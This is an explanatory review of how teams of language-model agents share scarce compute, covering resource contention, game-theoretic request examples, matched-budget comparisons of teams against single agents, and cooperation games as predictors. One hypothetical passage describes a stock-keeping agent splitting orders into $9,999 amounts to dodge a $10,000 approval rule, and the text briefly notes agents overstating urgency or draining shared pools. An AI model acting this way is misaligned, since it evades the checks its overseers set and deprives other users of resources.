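# Teams of language-model agents sharing scarce compute: how they fail and how to coordinate them

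## Agent teams and the resources they share

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, chooses actions such as running code, editing files and starting jobs on a computing cluster. Agents working at the same time usually share one supply of computing power, and their combined demand sometimes exceeds it, which engineers call contention. Research on how artificial agents coordinate is older than today's language models, and the theory of shared resources is older still, but agents that run experiments on real hardware are new.

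### Agents and teams

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. The model does the planning. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new text. At each step the model can use only the text the harness supplies, called its context. Providers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually bill by the token.

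A team is several agents working in separate contexts on the same project or the same resource. Even if they all run on the same model, one agent learns what another has just done only by reading a message or a file, or by noticing that the machine is busy. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a product with the usual parts: a lead session that starts the others, a separate context for each teammate, a shared task list, and mailboxes for messaging one another. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task. Anthropic labels the feature experimental and disables it by default.

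Such teams are in use in 2026, although the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn whose agents run parallel training trials on a shared pool of GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning.

### How a team runs an experiment

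Suppose a team wants to make a small model more accurate. An agent reads the earlier results and proposes a change, perhaps a different mix of training data. It writes the code and submits a job, which is a program together with a request for resources. A scheduler puts the job in a queue and starts it when those resources are free. Scheduling doesn't require a language model. In *AlphaLab* (2026), an ordinary program tracks free GPUs, submits the jobs, and gives each freed GPU to the highest-priority waiting task.

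After submitting a job, an agent waits for the result, often for hours. If it checks every minute whether the job has finished, it spends tokens on each check. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that train models in which the submit command returns immediately, the job runs in the background, and the agent receives the result when it is ready. This lets one agent run several experiments at once.

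Checking only whether the score went up does not distinguish a failed job from a failed idea. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) labels a trial "keep" if it ran properly and beat the best result so far, and "discard" if it ran properly but did not. A separate label marks jobs that crashed before using any GPU time, which provide no evidence about the idea.

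The order of these steps affects how much of the hardware does useful work. LinkedIn's searches run in rounds, typically of four trials. Each trial changes the same current best model, and no new trial starts until the whole round has finished. If three trials take one hour and the fourth takes three, the round holds four slots for three hours, or twelve slot-hours, but the trials use only six. Ray and colleagues accept this because every trial in a round then competes against the same model. How much GPU time is wasted depends on whether anyone else can use the GPUs in the meantime. At LinkedIn, agents release GPUs they are not using, and production systems can take GPUs back even from a running job, while the agent keeps its files and history.

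### What runs short

Six resources come up again and again, and they behave differently when agents use them and when agents leave them alone.

| Resource | What it is | In use | Left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | One graphics processor for one hour | The GPU is occupied for a time | The hour is lost |
| GPU memory | Space on the processor for the model and its data | Occupied until the job ends | Lost for that time |
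| Token budget | Total text, in tokens, that the team may consume | Used up | Keeps until the budget expires |
| Rate cap | Most tokens or requests per minute | That minute's allowance is used up | That minute's allowance is lost |
| Test runners | Machines that test code before it joins the shared version | Occupied until the test ends | The time is lost |
| Money | Pays for the rest | Used up | Keeps |

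An agent that uses fewer tokens leaves more for its teammates later, but leaving a GPU idle when nobody else wants it saves nothing, at least if the group owns the machine or has reserved it. If the group rents the GPU, it can save money by returning it. If a project has a fixed allotment of, say, 500 GPU-hours, each hour used leaves fewer for later, as with tokens.

The token budget and the rate cap are easy to confuse. Suppose a team has 10 million tokens left, an hour until the budget expires, and a cap of 100,000 tokens per minute. It can use at most 6 million tokens in that hour and the other 4 million will expire unused, so a team can waste tokens by saving them too long.

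A job that runs out of GPU memory usually crashes instead of slowing down, even if the processor has time to spare. For example, a job that needs 50 gigabytes won't fit on an 80-gigabyte card if another job is already using 50. Some clusters divide physical GPUs into slices for this reason. The cluster used for *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) has separate quotas for whole GPUs, slices, and machines without a GPU.

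Test runners are an important shared resource for teams that write software. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) set up a case in *Worse Together* in which four users' agents share one or two test runners and want to get their code changes into a release. With two runners, half-hour tests and three hours to the deadline, the agents have time for twelve test runs between them, and a careless resubmission uses up one of those runs.

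Money buys more of most of these resources, though not always when a team needs them. It has to cover both inference for the agents' analysis and computing to train and evaluate models, which Zhou and colleagues treat as separate expenses. A team can run out of tokens while its GPUs sit idle, or have plenty of ideas but no GPUs free to test them. Zhou and colleagues gave each agent its own eight-GPU machine so that agents wouldn't compete for GPUs, but an agent with nothing to run leaves all eight idle.

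### One goal or several users

In a shared-goal team, all agents work toward the same result, such as the best model that one research group can train by Friday. It doesn't matter whose job runs as long as the project advances. In a multi-user team, each agent serves a different person who wants their own jobs done. Paliskara and colleagues study such teams, including one in which researchers' agents share an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. A multi-user team can also form without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues observe that agents acting for different people in one organisation can run into each other through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

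Several users can share one agent or each have their own. A coordinator is a single agent that handles every user's requests in one context. In a peer-to-peer team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. A silent team also has one agent per user, but the agents do not message one another. A team may also have a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others or decides the allocation.

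Agents with the same owner do not always share a goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with two agents, one that keeps products in stock and one that keeps cash from being tied up in unsold inventory. The cash agent delays orders and then demands approval for any above $10,000, so the stock agent starts placing orders of $9,999. A research group could create a similar conflict by telling each agent to get the best score on its own sub-project. Each agent would then have a reason to hold on to GPUs that the group needs elsewhere.

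Agents have a common interest when they rank the possible outcomes in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies this strictly, so two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not have a common interest, however similar their goals sound. Agents that do have one can coordinate mostly by sharing information. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since nobody gains by lying or deviating. Announcements are less reliable between agents of different users, because an agent may overstate how urgent its job is, so a multi-user team tends to need rules as well as messages.

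### Two agents and eight GPUs

In a small example, agents A and B serve different users and share a machine with eight GPUs for a twelve-hour night. Each agent makes one request at the start, for either four or six GPUs, without seeing the other's request. The scheduler follows a crude rule. If both agents ask for four, both jobs run at once. If one asks for six and the other for four, the first gets six and the second runs on the remaining two. If both ask for six, the jobs take turns running on six GPUs. Each user cares only about how many GPU-hours their own job receives.

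| | B asks for 4 | B asks for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks for 4** | A 48, B 48 | A 24, B 72 |
| **A asks for 6** | A 72, B 24 | A 36, B 36 |

If B asks for four, A gets 48 GPU-hours by asking for four and 72 by asking for six. If B asks for six, A gets 24 by asking for four and 36 by asking for six. Asking for six is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both ask for six and each gets 36. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice.

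Yet both would have 48 if both had asked for four. An outcome is a Pareto optimum if no participant can be made better off without making another worse off. The other three outcomes in the table are Pareto optima, but 36 each is not. A Pareto optimum can still be very unfair, as when one user gets 72 and the other 24.

The eight GPUs are a common-pool resource, meaning that many agents can draw on the supply and each use leaves less for the rest. The commons problem is that an agent that takes more keeps the gain, while others bear much of the loss. If B is already asking for six GPUs and A raises its request from four to six, A gains 12 GPU-hours and B loses 36. The other 24 are wasted because two GPUs now stand idle all night. Reid and colleagues describe a version in which agents share a pool of credits for calling a model, and the pool refills once a day. No agent has a reason to conserve,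 so the pool runs out well before the refill, and the agents that used little stall along with the rest.

Even if both agents promise to ask for four, each can still gain 24 GPU-hours by breaking its promise while the other keeps to it. The scheduler can remove this incentive by imposing a penalty equivalent to 30 GPU-hours on any request for six. Asking for six is then worth 42 GPU-hours if the other agent asks for four and 6 if it asks for six, while asking for four is worth 48 and 24 respectively. Asking for four is therefore the better choice whatever the other agent does.

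Changing the agents' goal can also change the outcome. If the charge is dropped and both agents try to maximize the total number of GPU-hours used, two requests for six yield a total of 72. Either agent could raise that to 96 by requesting four instead, so the wasteful outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

These incentives don't determine what a language model will do. It may ask for four because its training made it accommodating, or for six because its user sounded worried. The example also assumes that the agents share the machine only once. If they share it every night, each can respond to a greedy request by making one the next night, and the prospect of retaliation may be enough to keep both at four.

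### Three kinds of failure

The pair that ends up with 36 GPU-hours each has a conflict of interest. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome that is not Pareto optimal among agents whose goals partly differ. By that definition, the split of 72 and 24 is not a conflict, even though one user gets three times as much as the other.

Agents can also fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. Suppose a project has eight GPUs and two jobs, one that needs six GPUs and one that needs two, and its two agents each pick a job without consulting the other. If they pick different jobs, all eight GPUs are in use. If both pick the larger job, only one copy can run at a time, which leaves two GPUs idle, and the second run repeats the first. Either way of dividing the jobs works, so the agents only need to settle on one, as drivers settle on a side of the road. A task list that lets only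 one agent claim each job is enough.

Other failures come from a lack of skill. An agent might request six GPUs for a job that would fit on one, misread a log, or forget to cancel a hung job. It would make the same mistakes if it had the machine to itself. Hammond and colleagues separate such incompetence from the failures they classify by the agents' goals. Those include collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers fix prices. Collusion has little bearing on agents that are supposed to share a cluster.

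These failures can look identical from the outside because each can leave GPUs idle. One way to distinguish them is to give an agent the same job with no competitors, a control that Paliskara and colleagues call "solo". If the agent still wastes GPUs, the problem is its skill. If it does well alone, the next step is to let the agents see one another's plans. The problem was probably coordination if the waste then disappears, but waste that persists when the agents understand the situation points to their incentives. The test is imperfect because reading messages uses tokens and gives an agent new things to misunderstand.

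The diagnosis also affects whether it makes sense to wait for better models. Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflicts may get worse, however, because a more capable agent is also better at getting the six GPUs for its own user.

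## Deciding whether a team is worth its compute

Conflicts and coordination failures take at least two agents, so the simplest way to avoid them is to run only one. A team is worth running only if its benefits outweigh the compute it uses on messages, repeated work and misunderstandings. Ten agents will often beat one agent that uses a tenth as much compute, but they might have done just as well without exchanging a message, so the result doesn't justify a team. A fairer test has a matched budget, which lets each arrangement use the same amount of a stated resource.

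### Four ways to spend the same budget

Suppose a research group can afford 120 agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. It has at least four options:

- One agent works for 120 hours.
- Ten agents work separately for 12 hours each, and the group keeps the best result.
- Ten agents work as one team for 12 hours.
- Five teams of two work for 12 hours, and the group keeps the best team's result.

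Keeping the best result requires a way to score results, such as timing a program or checking a proof by computer. Without one, somebody has to pick the winner by judgment, which can be slow and unreliable.

Letting one agent work longer may improve its score very little. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran 101 separate agents for 12 hours on Graph Node Classification, a task in which an agent writes a program that sorts the points of a network into categories. The average score was 52.0 out of 100 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two separate agents working for six hours use as much compute as one working for twelve, and the better of the two scored 57.6 on average. A team of two reached 57.4 in six hours, so the gain came from the second attempt, not from communication between the agents. This is only one task, though,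 and the agents expected to have twelve hours, so they might have worked faster if they had expected six.

### The statistics of keeping the best result

A group that keeps only its best attempt benefits from variation, since a bad attempt costs it nothing beyond the compute. How much it benefits depends on the average score of one attempt, the spread of scores around that average, and the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

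expected best = mean + standard deviation × a(N)

Here the standard deviation measures the spread, N is the number of attempts, and a(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Wang and colleagues give these values:

| Attempts (N) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(N) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

Going from one attempt to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations. Going from ten to a hundred adds only another 0.97.

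In an invented example, a single agent scores 50 on average and a team of ten scores 62, both with a standard deviation of 10. With a budget of 100 agents, the group can run them separately and expect a best score of 50 + 10 × 2.51 = 75.1, or run ten teams and expect 62 + 10 × 1.54 = 77.4, so teams are better. With a budget of 20 agents, the group can expect 68.7 from separate agents but only 67.6 from two teams. Making a tenth as many attempts lowers the expected best score by 13 points at the smaller budget and just under 10 at the larger one, while the teams' higher average adds 12 points at both.

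The spread of team scores also matters. If the standard deviation were 5, the best of ten teams would score about 69.7, and the separate agents would win by a wide margin. Teammates who copy one another's solutions could easily produce such uniform scores. A single team of 100 agents gets no benefit from spread because it makes only one attempt, so it would have to average more than 77.4 to beat the ten teams in the first example.

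Scores in machine-learning experiments are noisy, so a team's best result can look better than it is. Suppose 100 agents produce equally good models with a true score of 50, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The highest measured score will be about 75. A team that keeps the best result should therefore test the winner again on fresh data.

### When small teams win

Wang and colleagues compared these options on 12 tasks, including writing fast programs for GPUs, completing a formal mathematical proof and designing a stiff beam. They ran the agents on Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on their own GPUs. Each agent had its own workspace and usually 12 hours. Teammates shared a forum for posting and reading results, and no agent directed the others.

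With a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten teams outscored the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the average advantage across all 12 was 27%. With a budget of ten agents, the average advantage was 10%. Teams helped most on tasks where a lone agent rarely succeeded. On the proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

The formula does fairly well on Graph Node Classification, where a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. It predicts 81.7 for the best of 100 agents (measured: 81.5) and 92.1 for the best of ten teams (measured: 95.1). The formula does worse on tasks where many attempts fail outright or scores bunch up below a ceiling, but it still correctly predicted whether the agents or the teams would score higher on 9 of the 12 tasks.

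Larger teams were less successful. Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and on each one ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. A team of 64 also beat the team of 100 on all four tasks. They ran each of these large teams only once or twice per task. The forum may also explain part of the result, since its index showed members of the largest teams only the newest and the unread posts. Adding a team lead did not help either. On a task about locating the source of groundwater contamination, the best of ten teams with a lead scored 68.4, while the average team without one scored 76.5. Workers in the teams with a lead could not read one another's findings and had to wait for the lead to pass them on.

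None of these teams had to share scarce hardware. On the GPU tasks, each agent tested its programs on its own H100, a data-centre GPU, and rate limits never delayed model calls. A team of 100 on one of those tasks needed 100 H100s for testing and another 40 GPUs to run the model, all at the same time. The results therefore show what teams can do without contention. On a crowded cluster, queues could reduce the gain.

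### Why other studies reach different conclusions

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months earlier in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. They kept the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model fixed ("frozen") and used automated search to improve only the prompts. One search worked on a single agent, and the other on a team with a planner that set sub-goals, an executor that chose each action, and a critic that commented when progress stalled. Both searches could make the same number of model calls.

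On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, the single agent succeeded 75.4% of the time and the team 76.9%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent missed but failed seven that the single agent solved, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The two had equal budgets during the search for prompts, but in the final test the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, so the comparison favoured the team if anything. When Dylan and colleagues also let the team use two to three times as many calls during the search, the two tied at 73.9%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the team did worse, though that difference could also be chance.

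The search left the planner's and critic's custom instructions empty. Both roles still ran with default prompts, but they never changed the executor's decision. Since all three roles used the same small model on the same problem, the planner and critic probably had little to add. The experiment is too small to rule out a gain of a few percentage points.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) studied how spending more affects performance. Their main benchmark, ProgramBench, gives an agent a program it can run but whose source code it cannot read, and the agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Across 200 such tasks, a team lead with several workers outscored a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. They deliberately did not match budgets, so the result doesn't show whether several separate attempts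 for the same money would have done as well.

Their comparisons between teams are more useful for someone on a budget. A lead that delegated only planning matched the score of one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Planning here meant probing the program's behaviour before writing any code. A lead on GPT-5.6 Sol with planners on the much cheaper Luna achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its added cost. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored lower than Sol working alone. Extra planners kept helping up to 16, the largest number tested, while extra coders and testers stopped helping after four. Letting the agents message one another while they worked brought no gain.

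| Study | What was equal | What the extra agents did | Result for teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan and colleagues | Model calls during the prompt search | Advised one agent on its next step | No clear gain, at 1.8 times the calls in the final test |
| Samway and colleagues | The tasks, but not the spending | Investigated, wrote or tested code for a lead | Higher scores at three to seven times the cost |
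| Wang and colleagues | Number of agents and hours per agent | Tried different solutions and shared the results | Higher best score on 10 of 12 tasks |

These results are compatible. Extra agents seem worth adding when they bring back information that one agent lacks and could not have gathered with as little compute. The planner and critic in ALFWorld mostly repeated work the executor had already done. Planners in ProgramBench discovered things about the hidden program that the lead did not yet know, and the agents with a forum tried different solutions and could measure which worked.

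The strength of the model matters too. Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and teams beat separate agents at every budget on only three. The separate agents often did so well that a team had little left to improve.

### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest comparison of task types. It tests 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using the same prompts and tools and a matched budget of reasoning tokens. The table gives the success rate of one agent and the relative change across four kinds of team.

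| Task | One agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

Financial analysis splits up well, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, but crafting an object in Minecraft does not. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three steps. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting role was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

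The latest version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), puts most weight on how well one agent does alone. Teams rarely helped once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. On the software and command-line benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That seems right, because the table includes exceptions. Some teams beat a single agent on office tasks even though the single agent scored well above 45%, and most teams did worse than a single agent on command-line work even though the single agent scored below 45%. Six benchmarks are also too few to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of work that is hard to divide.

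Two details of Kim and colleagues' study limit its comparison with Wang and colleagues'. When the agents worked independently, a program joined their answers together without choosing the best, so their poor results are not evidence against keeping the best attempt. The agents also had to divide a small token budget, so in teams of more than three or four, each agent had little room to reason. In the forum experiments, every member of a team of ten had a full session.

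The token budgets may not have been fully equal either. A single agent and a team with a lead had nearly the same average success rate, but the single agent achieved about three times as much success per token, so teams must have used tokens that the matching did not cover.

### Where the cost of coordination comes from

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve and split the information in each between two copies of the same model. They defined the collaboration tax as the score of one agent with all the information minus the score of the pair. Among the 11 models tested, the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a map, and least on puzzles about satisfying a list of constraints.

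The failures were traced to four stages of the conversation. Agent A might know how much memory each job needs while agent B knows how much is free on each GPU, and together they have to place the jobs.

- **Grounding:** every claim must come from something that A or B actually knows. If A makes up a figure for the free memory, the plan is probably lost.
- **Querying:** A has to ask B for the figures it lacks.
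- **Integration:** one of them has to set out both lists together before choosing a plan.
- **Re-derivation:** the other has to work through the plan again instead of simply agreeing.

Adding one instruction for each stage to the prompt closed a substantial part of the gap, so weak reasoning can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier maze experiment, *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), letting the stronger of two agents start recovered most of the loss. Both experiments split information between two agents when one could have held it all, so they measure the performance lost to coordination but not any possible gains from using a team. They also suggest not splitting information that fits in one agent's context.

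Coding teams have similar problems. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other. A program then merged their changes and tested both features. Over 652 tasks, pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. Across all the models, the average drop in success from one agent to two was 30%, and the drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

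Khatua and colleagues identified three causes. Messages were vague, inaccurate or too late to be useful. Agents broke promises about what they would change and where. They also misunderstood what their partner was doing, so they duplicated work or overwrote it. Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate, since two changes can merge cleanly and still not work together. The researchers chose features that touch the same code, so agents working on unrelated files should lose less.

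### Whether newer models coordinate better

The gap has narrowed, at least in some settings. Sun and colleagues found that the collaboration tax was smaller in more capable models, though even the best ones still had it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the largest teams proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few of them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also sharing files extensively, but the games were bad in every case.

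Anthropic also tested groups of four agents in which each member held a fact that the others needed. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. But more capable models don't always cooperate better. In the cooperation game in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

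CooperBench's leading models date from 2025, and rerunning it on current ones would be the most direct check of whether its results still hold. Even a large improvement wouldn't settle whether to use a team, because better models also do better alone, which leaves less for teammates to add.

### Testing a team before paying for it

A comparison between a team and a single agent should match whichever resource limits the project. A group that pays by the token should match tokens, including those that agents spend on messages and failed attempts. A group with a fixed allotment on a cluster should match GPU-hours, including those used by crashed jobs and those that an agent reserved but left idle. Before a deadline, elapsed time may matter most, but teams are not always faster. In Samway and colleagues' study, a team whose lead waited for each worker to finish took more than three times as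 long as a single agent.

On a shared cluster, adding agents may not increase the number of experiments. Suppose a group has eight GPUs and each experiment occupies one of them for two hours, so the cluster finishes four experiments an hour. An agent that needs 15 minutes to read a result and submit the next experiment can keep all eight GPUs busy by itself, so a second agent is worth its compute only if it leads to better ideas. If each experiment takes half an hour, the cluster finishes 16 an hour, and keeping the GPUs busy takes four such agents.

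A fair comparison also requires the team and the separate agents to work on the same problem. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per finding. Separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per finding. But the separate agents were told to concentrate on each project's core directories, and about half of the team's findings were elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per finding. The two methods had only 12 findings in common.

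A group can run the test in five steps:

1. Run a single agent about ten times on a sample of the real work. Record the score, tokens, GPU-hours and elapsed time, and also the score at the halfway point, to see whether longer sessions help. If one agent already does nearly as well as possible, stop here.
2. Use the same runs to estimate the best of several separate attempts, by averaging the best score over every possible subset. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected score is 5.4 for one attempt and 7.1 for the better of two. If nothing can score the results automatically, compare average results instead.
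3. Run several small teams, of between two and ten agents, with the same tools and the same access to information. If the agents will serve different users, also try a coordinator, which did better than separate agents in the tests by Paliskara and colleagues.
4. Compare the arrangements at the budget of the real project, since teams that lose with 20 agents can win with 100. Retest the winning results on fresh data.
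5. Choose the team if its lead is larger than the differences that chance produces between repeated runs. If it only ties, choose separate agents, because they have fewer ways to fail.

When there is a deadline, a team that reaches the same result sooner may be worth the extra tokens, provided that the GPUs it needs would otherwise be idle.

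## Choosing models: do cooperation games predict teamwork in science?

Choosing a model for a team by trying every candidate on the real work can be expensive. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) propose a cheaper test in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 models play six games from behavioural economics, then ran models from that set in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. If play in the games predicts how well teams do this work, a group could use the games to shorten its list of candidates.

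All 41 models have public weights and between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues left out the leading commercial models partly to afford more variety and partly to keep the commercial models that scored the reports from scoring their own work. The results are therefore about fairly small models.

### The payoffs of the six games

In each game, ten copies of one model play in two groups of five. Most games last five rounds, and each model played each game 50 times.

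| Game | What each player chooses | What each player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Effort from 0 to 10 | Twice the lowest effort among all ten players, minus own effort |
| Common pool | Tokens to take from a pool of 100, up to 10 | Tokens taken, plus a tenth of three times what remains |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, then tokens to spend on punishing members of its own group | The common-pool payoff, minus tokens spent, minus 2 for each token others spend on punishing it |
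| Collective risk | Tokens to contribute in each of ten rounds, out of 10 | Tokens kept, with a 50% chance of losing them all if total contributions stay below 100 |
| O-Ring | Units to withdraw from a pool of 200, up to 10 | 20 if both groups produce enough, otherwise 0, minus units withdrawn |
| Public goods | How to split 10 tokens between keeping them, a group pool and a global pool | Tokens kept, plus a fifth of twice the group pool, plus a tenth of 1.5 times the global pool |

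In weakest-link, players who all choose 10 earn 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 each. If one of them drops to 4, that player earns 4 and the other nine earn 2 × 4 − 10 = −2. Nobody gains by dropping, so everyone choosing 10 is a Nash equilibrium. So is every other common level, because a player who raises their effort alone earns less. If everyone chooses 4, for example, each earns 4, and a player who moves up to 5 alone earns only 3. The players have no conflict of interest, but they need enough trust to settle on 10 when 0 is the safe choice.

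The common pool does set players against one another. Each token a player takes is worth 1 to that player but lowers everyone's share of the remainder by 0.3, so the taker gains 0.7 and the other nine lose a total of 2.7. If all ten players take 0, each earns 30, and if all take 10, each earns 10. Yet taking 10 is always the best choice for an individual player, just as asking for six GPUs was for agents A and B. The game pays out the remainder at once, so it doesn't model pools that regrow between rounds.

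Sanctions can remove that incentive. A player who takes 10 tokens instead of none gains 7, but loses 8 if the four other members of the group each spend one token on punishment. The punishers lose the tokens they spend, though, so a selfish player would leave punishment to the others. Players also can't punish the other group.

O-Ring is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. Withdrawing units from the pool is how a player invests in its group's work, so "withdrawal" here means nearly the opposite of holding back. Each group's production is

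1,000 × the fraction of the pool left × the product of its five members' (withdrawal ÷ 10)

and both groups must reach 50. If everyone withdraws the same amount, the results are as follows.

| Each player withdraws | Pool left | Each group produces | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 23.4 | −5 |
| 6 | 70% | 54.4 | 14 |
| 7 | 65% | 109.2 | 13 |
| 10 | 50% | 500 | 10 |

A withdrawal of 5 is too little, 6 is enough, and anything above 6 is wasted. The average withdrawal alone does not show whether a group succeeds. If four members of each group withdraw 7 and the fifth withdraws 2, the average is 6, but each group produces only 33.6.

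In the collective-risk game, ten players who each contribute one token a round reach the threshold and keep 90 tokens each. If nobody contributes, each player has an even chance of keeping 100 tokens or none, an average of 50. In the public goods game, a token in the group pool returns 0.4 to the player who gave it but 2 to the group in total. Each player earns 10 if everyone keeps all their tokens, 15 if everyone puts them in the global pool and 20 if everyone puts them in the group pool.

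The paper makes some mistakes about these rules. It gives the fair contribution in the collective-risk game as about 1.25 tokens a round, which would be right for eight players but not for ten. Among the printed prompts, one for the public-goods game also gives the group size as eight, and the sanctions prompt divides the pool among eight players. These mistakes don't change which choice is selfish, but a model that carefully calculates the payoffs would get those of a slightly different game.

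### How the models played

The models did far better at coordinating than at restraining themselves. In the weakest-link game, 64% of the results were close to the best outcome for the group, compared with 2.4% in the public goods game and 0.5% in the common pool game.

Some of the apparent cooperation may only be a tendency to choose large numbers. Three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B, put nearly maximal effort into the weakest-link game (9.9 to 10), which looks cooperative. But they also took nearly the maximum from the common pool (9.5 to 10) and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round to the collective-risk game, where one was enough. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 adjusted more to the game. They took 4.1 to 5.3 tokens from the common pool and contributed 1.0 to 2.1 in the collective-risk game, but their effort in the weakest-link game was sometimes lower.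 A high score in one game is therefore weak evidence of cooperation without the results from the other games.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far each model's play was from the best group outcome, on a scale from 0 (the Pareto optimum) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium). A tenfold increase in model size brought play 0.058 closer to the optimum. The choice of game made a much larger difference, with play in weakest-link 0.523 closer to the optimum than play in the collective-risk game. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not credibly more selfish, meaning that the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) included zero. Earlier experiments had suggested that these models would be more selfish.

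Prompts had some influence too. Theory-of-mind prompting asks an agent to think about what the other players believe and are likely to do. It brought play 0.035 closer to the optimum. Asking models to reason step by step had no credible effect.

### A science team with one credit pool

For the second half of the study, Kumar and colleagues generated four artificial datasets, so they knew the true patterns in each:

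- **Ecology:** populations of several species that affect one another, with an abrupt change in how the system behaves.
- **Anomaly detection:** unusual readings from several sensors.
- **Biomarkers:** subtypes of patients who respond differently to a treatment.
- **Geospatial mapping:** the distribution of a resource across an area.

Four teams of two or three agents worked on a dataset in sequence. One team prepared and described the data, one built a statistical model, one evaluated the model, and one wrote the report. The writing team could not run code, so it depended on the files the other teams left. Agents could message another team, ask it for extra work, or ask it to start again, and the members of each team discussed their progress in two short rounds.

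All four teams paid for their tokens from a single credit pool, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. The pool started with $0.50, $1, $2.50, $5 or $10, depending on the run. In some runs every agent could see the whole balance, in others only its own team's spending, and in the rest neither. Agents received a warning to finish concisely when 30% of the pool remained, and another to finish at once when 15% remained. If the pool ran out, the work stayed incomplete.

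Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave each report three scores between 0 and 1. Completeness depends on how many of seven standard sections, from abstract to conclusion, have real content. Quality covers the methods, the statistics and the use of earlier teams' work. Accuracy measures how many of the true patterns the report identifies.

The size of the budget made almost no difference. In their appendix, Kumar and colleagues estimate that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of the budget changes accuracy by +0.002, quality by +0.002 and completeness by −0.002, and none of these effects is credible. Hiding the balance raised quality by 0.011, which is credible but tiny, and had no credible effect on accuracy or completeness.

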